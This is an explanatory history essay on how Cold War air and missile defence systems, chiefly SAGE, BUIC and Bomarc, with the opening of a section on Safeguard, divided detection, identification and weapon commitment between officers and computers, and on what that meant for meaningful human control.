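# Human Decisions in Computer-Aided Targeting: The Cold War Air and Missile Defence Model and Its Limits

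## How a person can be placed in a chain of decisions to fire

Air defence means finding hostile aircraft and missiles and destroying them before they reach their targets. In the 1950s the United States began using digital computers for part of this work. The computers gathered radar data and kept a current picture of the sky, which officers used to decide what to shoot at. Engineers call such software a decision support system because it gathers, filters or ranks information for the person who decides. Some later systems label aircraft as hostile, some propose targets, and some can fire without waiting for human approval. Governments, lawyers and engineers therefore disagree about whether the person at the console still controls the use of force. Much of the dispute concerns "meaningful human control", a proposed requirement that people have enough information, time and authority for an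 attack to be their own decision.

### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is the firing of a weapon at a particular target. In air defence, it comes near the end of a chain of six steps, and a person or a machine can carry out each step.

| Step | Question | How a person does it | How a machine does it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detect | Is something there? | Watches a radar display for a moving echo | Flags any radar return above a set strength |
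| Track | Where is it going? | Marks successive positions on a board | Calculates position, speed and course from successive returns |
| Identify | Whose is it? | Looks for a matching flight plan, or sends a fighter to look | Sends a coded radio query, or searches stored flight plans |
| Assign a weapon | What should engage it? | Chooses among the bases and batteries that are ready | Calculates which weapons can reach the target, and where |
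| Fire | Does the weapon go? | Gives the order or presses the switch | Launches once preset conditions hold |
| Assess | Did it work? | Hears the pilot's report and watches the echo | Checks whether the returns continue |

Tracking involves judgement. Radar produces a separate echo each time the antenna sweeps past an aircraft, and a person or program has to decide whether each new echo came from the same object as the previous one. The linked echoes form a track, which is a running estimate of the object's position, speed and course. When two aircraft cross, the track can jump from one to the other.

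Identification is the step that labels a track friendly, unknown or hostile. An ordinary radar echo does not show an aircraft's nationality, so the usual aid is IFF (identification friend or foe), a radio query that a friendly aircraft's transponder answers with a code. A correct answer is good evidence that the aircraft is friendly, but silence is much weaker evidence that it is hostile, because a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder would not answer either. Whoever assigns the weapon normally works from the track and its label without rechecking the echoes, so an early mistake can persist through to the decision to fire.

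### Air defence before computers

During the Battle of Britain in 1940, the Royal Air Force directed its fighters through a network of people and telephones. Radar crews phoned their reports to a filter room, where staff merged them into numbered tracks and passed these to the headquarters that commanded the fighters. The United States built its own network after the war. The work became more urgent in September 1949, when, according to MIT Lincoln Laboratory, an American weather aircraft landed in Alaska with filter papers carrying debris from a Soviet atomic explosion.

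Keesler Technical Training Center's *BUIC III System Analysis* (1968), a US Air Force student text, describes how the American network ran. At each radar station, a radar operator watched the echoes on his display for signs of movement. When he found an aircraft, he called out its range and azimuth (distance and compass direction) to a plotter, who marked the position on a large vertical board. Successive marks formed a track. The staff then looked for a filed flight plan that would explain it. They also reported the track by voice to neighbouring stations and to a Control Center responsible for several sites. If nobody could identify the aircraft, or if it had to be stopped, the Control Center ordered an airbase to send up a fighter. An interceptor controller at the radar station, using his own radar display and another operator's height readings, guided the pilot towards the target by radio.

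People did all the interpreting in this arrangement. IBM's *Introduction to AN/FSQ-7 Combat Direction Central and AN/FSQ-8 Combat Control Central* (1959), written for the computers that replaced the arrangement, describes detection, evaluation and interception as completely dependent on human operation. A report passed through four or five people before it reached a pilot, and each handover took time and risked a misheard number.

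This was tolerable for a single slow aircraft, but the Air Force was worried about a large raid. According to Keesler Technical Training Center, the system was plainly inadequate by 1950. Radar coverage had gaps, which the Air Force tried to fill in 1951 by reviving the wartime Ground Observer Corps, whose members reported the aircraft they sighted to filter centres. This improved coverage but gave people even more reports to plot by hand. Tests indicated that, in a mass attack, voice reports and hand plotting would not keep the picture accurate and current enough to direct fighters. MITRE, the engineering corporation that grew out of the replacement programme, lists four weaknesses that the new system had to fix: interception at high speed, radar cover at low altitude, the handling and tracking of air traffic, and the processing and display of data. The last two concern information, so better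 fighters would not have fixed them.

Nobody ever found out how badly the manual system would have done, and the estimates came from people with budgets to defend. McMullen's *The Birth of SAGE*, the Air Defense Command's own history, reports claims, based on wartime experience and post-war exercises, that the network under construction in late 1950 would stop between 5 and 30 per cent of an attacking bomber force. A group of scientists who met in the summer of 1952 put the figure for existing and planned defences at 20 per cent at best, and thought a concentrated effort could raise it to 60 or 70. General Hoyt Vandenberg, the Air Force chief of staff, was unmoved. He told a congressional committee in March 1953 that any defence which stopped a quarter of its attackers was highly capable, and that the Germans had lost only six to eight per cent of their bombers in the Battle of Britain. The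 weak point in his comparison is that such losses wear down an air force that has to return night after night, but a force with atomic bombs might need to attack only once.

The same summer study recommended a line of warning radars across the far north, from Alaska to Baffin Island. Ward (2020) explains that the planners wanted the radars to detect aircraft automatically, because manual watching at the time required large crews and caused unacceptable delays. Under this plan, a machine would take over detection, the first step in the chain, in a place where it was hard to keep enough alert operators at the screens.

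### The time left for a decision

A short formula gives the time a person has to decide:

t = (D1 − D2)/v − m

D1 is the distance at which radar detects the target, and D2 is the last distance at which firing still works. The target's speed is v, and m is the time the machine needs to process the data. The time left for the human decision is t.

Suppose radar detects a bomber 400 km away, flying at 800 km/h, and firing works only until the bomber is 100 km away. The bomber covers the 300 km in between in 22.5 minutes. Processing takes 2 minutes, which leaves the officer about 20 minutes to decide. That is enough time to telephone the civil aviation authorities, wait for a few more radar sweeps, or send a fighter to look. These round numbers are illustrative and do not describe any particular system.

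Doubling the bomber's speed to 1,600 km/h cuts the officer's decision time by more than half. The crossing takes 11.25 minutes, but processing still takes 2, which leaves 9.25 for the decision. Even that figure is too high, because D2 also depends on speed. Say the 100 km consists of a 60 km zone that the bomber must not enter, plus the 40 km it flies during the weapon's three-minute flight. At twice the speed, it flies 80 km in those three minutes, so D2 rises to 140 km and the officer has under eight minutes. Low flying leaves even less time. If the bomber stays below the radar's line of sight until it is 150 km away, the officer has less than two minutes even at the original 800 km/h.

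The number of targets matters as well as speed. The formula covers one target and one decision, but an officer who must deal with twenty bombers in turn has about a minute for each, even in the comfortable case.

In the manual system, the time spent calling, plotting and telling takes the place of m. Suppose this relay took 6 minutes where a computer would need 2. Against one bomber at 800 km/h, the difference is minor: the officer has 16.5 minutes instead of 20.5. At 3,000 km/h the whole crossing takes 6 minutes, so the manual relay leaves the officer no time, while the computer leaves 4 minutes. The best argument for the Cold War arrangement is that a fast machine in the early steps leaves more time for a person in the later ones. But with these distances and 2 minutes of processing, the officer has no time left at 9,000 km/h, a speed that no bomber approached but that long-range ballistic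 missiles exceed.

### Fitts's list

To give some of the steps to machines, designers needed a rule for deciding which ones. The best-known answer of the period came from a 1951 report on air traffic control, edited by the psychologist Paul Fitts. It lists eleven statements about what people and machines each do better. *Why the Fitts list has persisted throughout the history of function allocation* (de Winter and Dodou, 2011) reprints the list in full.

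According to the list, humans were better at detecting faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for a long time and recalling the relevant part, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general conclusion), and exercising judgement. Machines of the day were better at responding quickly and applying force smoothly, doing repetitive work, storing information briefly and then erasing it, reasoning deductively and computing, and doing many things at once.

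For air defence, the list suggests that a machine should keep a hundred plots up to date, since that work is repetitive, computational and simultaneous, and that an officer should judge whether an unidentified aircraft over the Atlantic is a bomber or a lost airliner. Fitts and his colleagues were writing about civil and military air traffic, so their list is better read as a clear statement of how engineers thought than as a blueprint that air defence designers copied. The list assigned detection to humans in 1951, but a year later the planners of the Arctic radar line wanted to automate it. Fitts and his colleagues had allowed for such changes, writing that "we cannot foresee what machines can be built to do in the future".

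Later researchers, including Sidney Dekker and David Woods, objected to dividing tasks between people and machines at all. These critics, whom de Winter and Dodou discuss, reject the assumption that a machine can take over a task and leave the rest of the work unchanged. They argue that a computer's strength creates new strengths and weaknesses, often unexpected ones, instead of cancelling a human weakness. De Winter and Dodou defend the list as a rough theory that tasks machines do better get automated. That seems right as far as it goes, but the critics' point is more troubling for weapons, because an officer who no longer plots tracks has a different job and may be worse at noticing that a track is wrong.

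The 1951 report partly anticipated this, urging great caution about assuming that people could monitor a complex automatic machine and take over when it broke down. De Winter and Dodou credit it with identifying, decades early, what researchers later called the ironies of automation.

### In, on and out of the loop

Writers on weapons usually describe the person's place with three phrases. With a human *in* the loop, no weapon fires at a target until a person approves. With a human *on* the loop, the machine may fire by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human *out of* the loop, the machine selects and engages targets without human involvement.

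The wording draws heavily on *Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic (IHRC). Official usage is different. According to Human Rights Watch and IHRC's *Review of US Policy on Killer Robots* (2013), the US Defense Department's directive on the subject uses "autonomous weapon system" both for weapons with a human out of the loop and for those that a human supervises. The two organisations use "fully autonomous weapons" to include some systems that only technically have a person on the loop. Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) describes autonomous weapons systems as selecting and engaging targets on the basis of sensor processing rather than human inputs. People who disagree about whether a given weapon is autonomous may therefore just be using different definitions.

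Whether a human is in the loop also depends on which loop is meant. *Principles into Practice*, a text on the ethics of military AI, gives the example of AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot finds a track on the aircraft's radar, satisfies himself by various means that it is hostile, and releases the missile. The missile flies to a predetermined volume of space, switches on its own radar, picks up the track and calculates its path to the target. A human is in the loop for the decision to launch but not for the guidance to the target.

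Defining the loop as the decision to engage resolves that difficulty, since AMRAAM then has a human in the loop. The deeper problem is that a person can approve every shot and still contribute very little. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) grants the appeal of "in the loop" and "on the loop" as a simplified account of how people relate to automated processes, but questions the reassurance people take from being in either position. American nuclear weapons policy, which DiNapoli quotes, is more careful than most on this point. It applies the idea to "informing and executing" a president's decision, and so also covers the information on which the president acts.

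### Four stages of automation

Human-factors researchers, who study how people work with machines, had long ranked automation on a single scale of ten levels, on which more for the machine always meant less for the person. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work more finely, into four stages that a designer can automate to different degrees: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and acting. Detection belongs to the first stage. Tracking and identification are analysis, weapon assignment and the decision to fire are choice, and launch and guidance are action. Assessment starts the cycle again with new information.

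The *BUIC III* textbook describes how staff and computers divided the work of air defence. BUIC (Back-Up Interceptor Control) was a set of smaller computer centres that could take over from those of SAGE, the computer network that had run North American air defence since 1958. By 1968 most data entered a BUIC III centre in digital form and went straight into the computer, without anyone calling out ranges. Surveillance staff started and monitored tracks, while the program processed the underlying radar data. Identification was partly manual and partly automatic, using flight plans that staff entered on punched cards. Weapons staff then committed a fighter or an unmanned Bomarc missile against a track labelled "hostile". They ordered fighters into the air by voice, then guidance went over a data link, usually for fighters and always for Bomarc.

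In both the room with the plotting board and the later computerised system, no weapon left the ground until a person committed it. Both had a human in the loop, so the phrase doesn't distinguish them, even though most of the acquisition and much of the analysis passed to the computer between 1950 and 1968. The officer could still choose freely, but he chose from a display of what Keesler Technical Training Center described as "filtered and processed data".

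That trade-off need not be a bad one, because the plotting board also showed a filtered picture, and tired people did the filtering more slowly. BUIC III operators could also call up the radar data alongside the tracks and check any track they doubted. But checking takes time, so the time budget limits what a person can do in the four stages. With 20 minutes, an officer who sees the word "hostile" can send a fighter to test the label. With 90 seconds, he can only accept or reject it, with little to go on except the screen that supplied it. People in that position may lean towards acceptance, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. An officer who decides freely and with full authority can therefore still approve a shot at the wrong aircraft if the label is wrong.

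## SAGE, 1958: a computer that drew the picture for officers who chose the weapons

SAGE, the Semi-Automatic Ground Environment, divided the United States into sectors and gave each a direction centre. In these windowless concrete buildings, Air Force officers ran the air battle with the help of one enormous computer. MIT Lincoln Laboratory designed the system, IBM built the computers, and the first parts went into service in mid-1958. MITRE counts 24 direction centres at full deployment, with hundreds of radars sending them data. A backup system, BUIC III, existed to take over if SAGE failed.

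Three of the system's designers, Everett, Zraket and Benington, described it in *Sage*, a December 1957 paper, while the Air Force was still installing it. They reported that the computer had almost 60,000 vacuum tubes, a program of 75,000 instructions and room for over a million bits of data about its sector. It filled one floor of the building. Two floors up, more than a hundred officers and airmen worked in separate rooms for radar inputs, air surveillance, identification, weapons control, command and a few supporting jobs. Each centre had a second, identical computer, which received changes to the air picture several times a minute and could take over in a few seconds if the first one failed. The operators would hardly notice the switch.

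The simplest way to see who decided what is to follow one unknown aircraft flying in from the Atlantic towards Boston.

### From echo to track

At the radar station, a machine called the AN/FST-2 first turned the aircraft's radar echoes into short digital messages. Its builders, Ogletree, Taylor, Veitch and Wylen, explain how it worked in the Institute of Radio Engineers' *Proceedings of the Eastern Joint Computer Conference* (1958).

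As a radar beam sweeps across an aircraft, many of its pulses return an echo. For each range, the AN/FST-2 stored the results of the last N pulses and counted how many had produced an echo. It registered the leading edge of a target when the count rose to a threshold, n1, and the trailing edge when the count fell to a second, normally lower threshold, n2. It took the midpoint between the edges as the aircraft's bearing, so edges at 100 and 120 on its scale gave a bearing of 110.

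The threshold n1 in effect determines what counts as an aircraft. Noise gets through if it is too low, and faint aircraft are missed if it is too high. A technician set the threshold beforehand by plugging one circuit package or another into the machine, so nobody in the direction centre made that choice during a battle.

The designers had little choice but to filter at the radar. Les Earnest, an engineer who worked on SAGE from 1956 to 1960, explains in correspondence collected in Thelen's *IBM SAGE* that a raw radar signal carried too much information for an ordinary telephone line, but one short message per echo would fit. The link to the direction centre could carry up to 50 target messages a second, and in heavy traffic messages had to wait. The AN/FST-2 erased any that waited too long, on the assumption that the radar would detect the same aircraft again on its next sweep.

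At the direction centre, the computer put the reports from all the radars onto one map. It compared each new report with its stored tracks, and either extended a track or rejected the report. It made thousands of these decisions an hour, while operators in the air surveillance room watched and dealt with the cases that looked wrong to them. They could tell the computer to start a track on an echo it had not picked up, or hand a doubtful track to a colleague for special monitoring.

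The search radar gave range and bearing but no height. To get the height of the Boston aircraft, the computer sent a request to the radar station and swung a second antenna towards the target. An operator there turned a wheel until a horizontal line on his screen lay across the echo, then pressed a button to send the reading. Ron Sauro, whose comments Thelen reproduces, thinks the system's name included the word "semi-automatic" because the machine needed people to help it collect data through jobs like this. He takes it for granted that people made the decisions.

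### Identification

The track now went to the identification room. The computer helped the operators identify each aircraft using flight plans it had already received by teletype from an office that monitored expected air traffic. A track that followed a filed plan was easy to identify. If no plan fitted the Boston aircraft, an operator had to judge whether it was an airliner that had strayed, a military flight whose plan had gone missing, or a bomber.

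Everett and his colleagues class this as a tactical judgement for which the system required a person. The operator sat at a console with a 19-inch screen showing a map of the sector and entered his responses by pressing buttons. Many consoles also had a small second screen for text, such as the weather at several airbases. He could also use the telephone, which mattered for information that nobody had entered into the computer.

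Suppose he labelled the Boston aircraft hostile. The track then went to officers in another room.

### Choosing and guiding the weapon

In the weapons room, the screen showed the hostile track and predicted points where a weapon could intercept it. The computer also stored the status of the airbases and missile sites. The officer chose one of the available weapons and committed it. In *SAGE-BOMARC risks*, a recollection posted to an internet newsgroup, Earnest (1989) recalls that operators assigned weapons with a light gun, a pointing device with a pistol grip and trigger. They "shot" the symbols on the screen, much as players did in arcade games of the time.

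If the officer chose a fighter, the computer calculated its course and radioed steering commands to the cockpit, where the pilot followed a dot on a display. Early results were poor. In *Stories about SAGE*, a collection of veterans' memories, a retired fighter pilot recalls weaving back and forth after the dot for much of one of the first test flights. When he reviewed the flight with the controller and several programmers, they discovered that the program did not allow for the distance an aircraft needs to turn. He had been overshooting every turn by as much as six to eight miles, then overshooting the computer's corrections as well. An improved radio link later worked so well, he writes, that pilots and controllers almost stopped talking to each other.

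Even then, the pilot made a last decision. When he had the target on his own radar, he announced that he was taking control and directed the rest of the interception himself. He might also see passenger windows on the supposed bomber and realize it was an airliner.

Nobody had this chance with the Bomarc missile. On a launch command from the direction centre, the roof of the missile's shelter rolled back and the missile rose to the vertical. It took off if it had also received a complete set of guidance instructions. The computer steered it to the target area, and the missile's own radar guided the final dive. Some Bomarcs carried nuclear warheads. Both fighters and Bomarcs had a human in the loop, and the officer at the console made the same kind of choice for each, but with a Bomarc that officer was the last person who could catch a mistaken label, because there was no pilot to check the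 target.

### Why people kept the decision

The designers gave two reasons for leaving identification and weapon commitment to people. The reason given in the paper is that operators could recognise certain patterns in radar data faster and more meaningfully than any computer of the day, and that some tasks were "better performed by the man". This argument applies the reasoning of Fitts's list to a real weapon system.

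Benington gave the second reason when he answered questions at the conference. S. C. Redd of Bell Telephone Laboratories asked whether "semiautomatic" meant that a human ultimately controlled SAGE. Benington replied that in one sense it did, because the operators made better tactical decisions with an up-to-date, filtered picture. Redd then asked whether the computer could take over these manual functions, for example against faster aircraft or ballistic missiles. Benington said that SAGE could in theory commit weapons automatically, but the designers had felt that this should "primarily remain a human decision" in the initial design. They had mostly tried to automate existing air defence procedures without overthrowing them, which he called a type of conservatism shared by many other new users of computers.

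He did not say that a machine should never commit a weapon, and he gave no legal or moral argument. By referring to the "initial design", he left open what later designs would do. Several groups were already studying which parts of SAGE to automate further and, he added, which to make more manual, but military secrecy kept him from giving examples. The designers kept people where people already were and where they still did the job better, not because of a firm doctrine about human control. An engineer who accepted both reasons in 1957 could drop both a few years later if the computers improved and the Air Force got used to them.

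Some public accounts left out the officer completely. Popular Electronics' *SAGE Defense Operation* (1956) described a system that "determines the best assignments" of weapons and then directs them until the attacker is down. The article was wrong about who committed the weapon, though it gave a fair idea of where some of the engineering was going.

### What filtering did to the officer's control

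Every two and a half seconds, the computer generated about 200 types of display, containing up to 20,000 characters, 18,000 points and 5,000 lines in total. Each console received a selection that suited its operator's job. According to Everett and colleagues, some displays were always on the screen, and the operator could select others or ask for special ones. The computer could also force a display of very high priority on him. If it rejected an action, the small screen could show him why.

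The designers regarded this filtering as a great strength of the system, as important as the computer's ability to store a complete picture of the sector. They had reason to, because an officer is better placed with a summary that is two seconds old than with a plotting board that is several minutes old. The difference matters more as bombers get faster and leave less time to act.

But the summary limited what an officer could check. Suppose the officer in the weapons room doubts that the Boston track is a single aircraft. He can call up the radar data alongside the track, which is a real check on the tracking program because it may show that the computer has joined up echoes from two aircraft. But that data consists only of the messages the AN/FST-2 sent. If the AN/FST-2 filtered out a faint echo, or its thresholds turned a patch of noise into a target, the radar data contains the same error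 as the track. To go further back, he would have to ask somebody at the radar station, who would have to look at the right part of the sky before the next sweep or two changed the picture. No officer could rebuild the picture from the raw returns during an attack. He was free to disagree, in that nobody could make him fire, but he had very little evidence with which to challenge the computer's picture.

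The division into rooms had a similar effect. One man judged an aircraft's identity, and another, who had not weighed that evidence, chose the weapon. The sector commander could see the whole air situation on a large board, but the board showed projected photographs of the same computer displays.

Forced displays affected what an officer looked at before he decided whether to fire. An officer with ten tracks on his screen has to take them in some order, and in a fast attack that order may settle which bombers get through. When the program pushes one track in front of him, it follows a rule for what counts as urgent. The rule may well be a good one, but a programmer wrote it months earlier and so made part of the officer's choice for him.

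The rejection messages reversed the usual roles, since the person proposed an action and the program checked it. Most such checks are harmless because they block orders nobody would want carried out, such as sending up a fighter from a base that has none. But they covered only the mistakes that programmers had thought of. The retired pilot in *Stories about SAGE* recalls an exercise in which somebody sent a simulated nuclear Bomarc the "return to base" command meant for fighters. The program accepted it, and the simulated missile turned back towards its base. The Air Force then disabled the command for Bomarcs.

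By 1970 the Air Force had a unit of its own to maintain these rules. 26 NORAD Region's *SAGE Programming Agency* (1970), a manual for its staff, gives the unit's main task as converting operational requirements into changes to computer programs. According to the manual, most decisions about air defence strategy, tactics and weapons had a major effect on the programs. Commanders still made the decisions, but a decision took effect in a direction centre only after it had gone through an analyst, a coder and a series of tests. The manual identifies poor communication between the operators and the technicians as the most troublesome obstacle to using computers well.

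### The computer begins to propose the choice

Choosing a weapon is partly arithmetic. A controller has to work out which fighters or missiles can reach which bomber, where they will meet it, and how long that will take. Controllers used a circular slide rule for this until SAGE replaced it with a mathematical model called ATABE (Automatic Target and Battery Evaluation), which calculated interception points and matched weapons to targets. The Army also used ATABE in Missile Master, its control system for the Nike anti-aircraft missiles around American cities. A joint test programme tried the model on radar tracks of real bombers flying mock raids.

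An Army machine from the same period, the Multiweapon Automatic Target and Battery Evaluator (MATABE), shows how such a calculation works. It was originally intended for a different anti-aircraft system, the AN/GSG-2, and its engineers Eisenberg, Miller and Shafritz describe it in the same Institute of Radio Engineers conference volume. MATABE could handle 20 missile batteries and 32 targets. When a battery b finished an engagement and became free, the machine went through the targets t = 1 to 32 and calculated a figure of merit M(b, t) for each, a prediction of how well an engagement would turn out. M depended on the missile's flight time, the point of interception, whether the target was in range, the probability of a kill, and what other batteries had already done about that target. The machine then assigned the battery to the target with the highest M, or to none if no engagement was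 worthwhile.

All this took six-tenths of a second per battery, so the machine could work through all 20 batteries in about 12 seconds. In that time it could cover 640 pairs of battery and target, which an officer with a slide rule could not have done.

Still, the best target for one battery is not always the best for the city. Take two batteries and two bombers, with invented scores. Battery A scores 0.9 against the first bomber and 0.8 against the second. Battery B scores 0.7 against the first and cannot reach the second. If the machine evaluates A first, it assigns A to the first bomber, and no battery is left that can reach the second. A person who looked at both batteries together would assign A to the second bomber and B to the first. An officer might improve on the machine's choice in such cases, provided he has time to notice them.

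Once MATABE had completed its calculation, it normally started the engagement itself, without waiting for human judgement. Six "tactical monitors" sat alongside. Five had four batteries each, and the sixth, the master monitor, oversaw the whole battle and decided whether to use the machine. This arrangement put humans *on* the loop in 1957. Each monitor had a lamp for every battery, which went out when the machine began an evaluation. If the machine detected an error in its work on a battery, it put that battery back in the queue and the lamp flashed. The designers had thought hard about how a person would spot a malfunction during a raid, but the flashing lamp indicated only that the machine had failed to complete a calculation. It would not have flashed if the machine had calculated correctly for a friendly aircraft labelled hostile.

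SAGE stopped short of this, since an officer committed the weapon. But once the computer also suggests which weapon to use, the officer loses most of his practical ability to choose. He can accept the suggestion by pressing a button. He can also refuse it, but to do so sensibly he has to find a better one, which means redoing a calculation he cannot do at that speed. How far this went in any given centre depended on the crew. According to 26 NORAD Region, operators used switches to set whether a function ran automatically or semi-automatically. That statement covers the program's functions in general and does not establish that any crew ever let the computer commit a weapon.

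### How well it worked

No bombers attacked the United States while SAGE was in service, so the evidence on the system comes from trials, exercises and the opinions of people who worked on it.

Lincoln Laboratory first built a small prototype, the Cape Cod System, to find out whether a computer could process data from several radars at once. It could handle 32 tracks. Keesler Technical Training Center reports that the results impressed the Air Force so much that it decided to build the whole system the laboratory had recommended, which took about another five years. The trials showed that a computer could do the job, but with only 32 tracks they could not show whether the same methods would work against hundreds of aircraft while an enemy tried to spoil the data.

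In 1964, with the network complete, the Air Force tested how operators and equipment worked together at Luke Air Force Base in Arizona. Harold Sackman, a researcher who studied SAGE crews, considered the test conclusive evidence that people and machines were acting at the wrong moments relative to each other, and that the system often cut tracks short as a result. The published figures suggest how this might happen. A bomber at 800 km/h moves more than half a kilometre between one display and the next, and the designers promised only that each air defence routine would run at least once a minute, though many ran every few seconds. An operator may therefore be correcting a position that the aircraft has already left. When a track breaks, somebody has to establish that the new track is the same aircraft, or the identification is lost. The finding is awkward for the designers' scheme because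 people and machines could each do their jobs properly and still lose the aircraft, as the later critics of Fitts's list would have expected.

A former console operator recalls in *Stories about SAGE* that the computer took longer to get through its program as data piled up in heavy traffic, and that at 15 seconds "we would start dumping data". Crews avoided this by restricting what they let into the computer, so people were also filtering the data when a complete picture would have been most useful.

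Two veterans remember very different results from the exercises. Gary Odle, a weapons controller at the Duluth centre in the 1970s, remembers kill rates of about 99 per cent. He thought the exercises were a sham, because the attacking bombers always came in high and slow, through the middle of the radar coverage. Joe Romito, who served with a Nike missile brigade in San Francisco from 1968 to 1970, remembers exercises under the same name in which bombers used their jammers at full power. The missile units defeated a third of the attackers at best. The figures do not contradict each other, because the two men were in different services and measured different weapons. If anything, they suggest how much the results depended on whether the attacker cooperated.

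The most serious doubt about SAGE was whether it could withstand jamming. Earnest argues that jamming would have wiped out the radars' range information and blurred the bearings, causing the tracking programs to fail. He concludes that SAGE would have worked only in peacetime. Thelen, a former Nike missile technician, gives a simple example of how jamming would have overloaded the system. A jammer that broadcasts noise continuously produces a signal at every range along its bearing. If the AN/FST-2 divides the range into 100 steps, it reports one jammer as 100 aircraft in a row. At 50 messages a second, these reports occupy the telephone line for two seconds on every sweep of the radar. Ten jammers would produce 20 seconds' worth of messages. Since the AN/FST-2 held messages for only a few seconds, it would have erased most of them, both true and false.

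A radar operator with an ordinary screen would have seen a bright line pointing at the jammer. He would not have known the jammer's range, but he would have recognised the jamming at once. The designers had said that people recognised some patterns better than computers did, yet they put a computer that could not recognise this one between the radars and everyone in the direction centre.

Thelen's case is crude, and he says he is near the limit of his knowledge. The AN/FST-2 had circuits to suppress noise and clutter, and Earnest concedes that the Air Force later patched the system against countermeasures, but he insists that a much simpler system would have done better. Neither of them had seen SAGE under a real attack. The Air Force had bought the system to defend against a mass raid, which was still the situation it knew least about.

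### The Bomarc launch commands

Earnest's job included connecting the Bomarc missile to SAGE, and he describes two faults that he and his colleagues found. He gave this account from memory about thirty years later.

The first fault was in a test feature. Engineers at a missile site could put the launch controls into test mode and send the missiles simulated launch commands to check that the electronics responded correctly. The missiles stayed in place during the test, but if someone then switched back to "operate" without resetting each one individually, every tested missile would immediately rise and launch. Boeing changed the design soon after Earnest's group pointed this out.

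The second fault concerned the telephone lines that carried launch commands from the direction centre. Each missile site had two, on different routes, and a box that switched to the second if the first went dead. When both were dead, the box stayed connected to the second line, and its amplifiers turned the noise on that line into a stream of random bits. The engineers calculated that such a stream would take, on average, a little over two minutes to produce something that looked like a "fire" command for one of the missiles.

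A rough calculation helps explain why. A random stream of r bits a second will match a particular pattern of k bits after about 2^k / r seconds. If the lines ran at the 1,300 bits a second that SAGE used elsewhere, they would have carried about 156,000 bits in two minutes, which is close to 2^17. Noise would therefore have had to match only about 17 bits to produce a fire command. Each further bit doubles the wait, so a command with ten more bits would have increased it from two minutes to about a day and a half.

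The missile would not have taken off, because it also needed a complete set of guidance instructions within a short time, and the engineers showed that such a set was extremely unlikely to appear by chance. Earnest says that a couple of weeks after he wrote a report on the problem, both lines failed at a site in Maryland. One missile rose, began its launch sequence and then aborted. The fix was to disconnect the box when both lines were dead.

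The design kept a human in the loop by allowing only an officer's decision to produce a fire command. But the missile responded to a pattern of bits, so noise with the right pattern had the same effect as an officer's command. The length of the guidance message prevented a launch, without anyone intervening. Earnest's group had found the telephone-line fault while preparing to convince a government board that the second-generation Bomarc was safe enough for nuclear warheads. They had to prove that a malfunction was very unlikely to launch a missile and that one "berserk person" couldn't launch one alone. The board was therefore asking for more than human approval of each shot.

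### A technical need or an organisation's choice?

The usual explanation for why the United States built SAGE is that nothing else would have worked. McMullen's official history, *Command and Control Planning 1958-1965*, presents automation as the answer of 1952-53 to the Soviet bomber force. An Air Force advisory committee under MIT physicist George Valley had recommended automatic transmission of radar data and a central computer to improve tracking and weapons control. Bernd Ulmann's book on the SAGE computer, *AN/FSQ-7*, argues that once an earlier MIT machine had tracked aircraft successfully, it was clear that only a computer of this kind could solve the air defence problem.

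The historian Daniel Volmar explains SAGE differently, more as a product of organisations than as the answer to a technical need. His doctoral dissertation, *The Computer in the Garbage Can*, takes its title from a theory that problems and solutions arise separately in an organisation and are matched partly by chance, so people often have a solution before they have decided what it is for.

Earnest, an insider, offers considerable support for this view. He describes the Army's rival Nike system as SAGE's second opponent, besides the Soviet bomber. He also describes a study of the F-109, a proposed long-range fighter with a radar good enough to find bombers largely on its own. His group worked out how to scatter such fighters over many airfields so that they could keep fighting after an attack destroyed the SAGE centres. The Air Force had apparently expected SAGE's designers to reject a weapon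 that did not need SAGE. It had a colonel write a refutation and insisted that anyone who asked for the study receive the refutation too. The F-109 never went into mass production.

Earnest is less convincing on where the direction centres stood. MIT had recommended remote sites, but he claims that the Air Defense Command put many centres on bomber bases, which were certain targets, because those bases had the best officers' clubs. Frank Mertely, who helped to plan the installation in 1954, rejects this in *Stories about SAGE*. He writes that the planners' first priority was to avoid major targets, and that the bombers arrived later, when the Air Force dispersed them to more bases. In both accounts an attack on the bombers would also have hit the computers, but in Mertely's nobody had planned to put the two together.

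The technical case is strong on the need to replace manual plotting, which could not have kept up with a large raid of fast bombers. It is weaker on why the replacement had to be a single large computer in each sector, with every weapon dependent on it. Ulmann quotes Everett describing air defence as a problem of nationwide data handling that called for facilities for communication, filtering, storage, control and display. Anyone who describes the problem that way has already chosen a computer network as the answer. If the problem is to shoot down bombers after the enemy has destroyed the direction centre, the F-109 looks rather better. Volmar's kind of explanation therefore seems more useful for understanding the shape SAGE took, and the lack of interest in alternatives, than for understanding the decision to automate.

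It also fits what Benington said about the officers. The designers took an existing organisation, with its surveillance, identification and weapons staff, and added a computer to support it. People went on choosing the weapons partly because the Air Force already had staff for that job. This arrangement was at least possible against bombers, because the officers had minutes to decide. Redd had also asked about ballistic missiles, but Benington's answer did not deal with them. Those missiles had made the SAGE network obsolete by the time the Air Force completed it in 1963.

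## Safeguard, 1975: people who gave permission and a computer that ran the battle

Radar could follow a ballistic missile long before any weapon could stop one. The first German V-2 rockets hit England in September 1944, and within a month adapted radar sets were detecting them as they rose. Radar data soon gave the time and place of impact. Baucom (1989), in *Origins of the Strategic Defense Initiative*, recounts a scheme for anti-aircraft guns to fire a barrage into a rocket's predicted path. A likely kill would have taken 320,000 shells, of which about two per cent would have been duds. Some 6,400 unexploded shells would have fallen on London and done more harm than the rocket, so the Allies dropped the idea.

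The US Army later dealt with the problem of aim by using nuclear warheads, which can destroy a missile without hitting it. It put them on the interceptors of Safeguard, a system that protected the silos of Minuteman intercontinental missiles near Grand Forks, North Dakota. President Nixon had announced plans for up to twelve sites in March 1969, but a treaty with the Soviet Union and decisions in Congress cut the number to one. According to Spinardi's *The Rise and Fall of Safeguard* (2010), the Army declared the site fully operational on 28 September 1975. Congress voted almost immediately to close it, and the Army withdrew it from service the following February.

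Safeguard had two radars and two kinds of interceptor. The Perimeter Acquisition Radar found warheads at long range and passed their tracks to the Missile Site Radar, which also guided the interceptors. Time's *An ABM Primer*, written in July 1969 during the argument over whether to build the system, describes two layers of defence. The long-range Spartan was to intercept warheads above the atmosphere, at altitudes of 200 to 400 miles. The smaller, faster Sprint was to intercept those that got past Spartan, within 40 miles of the target.

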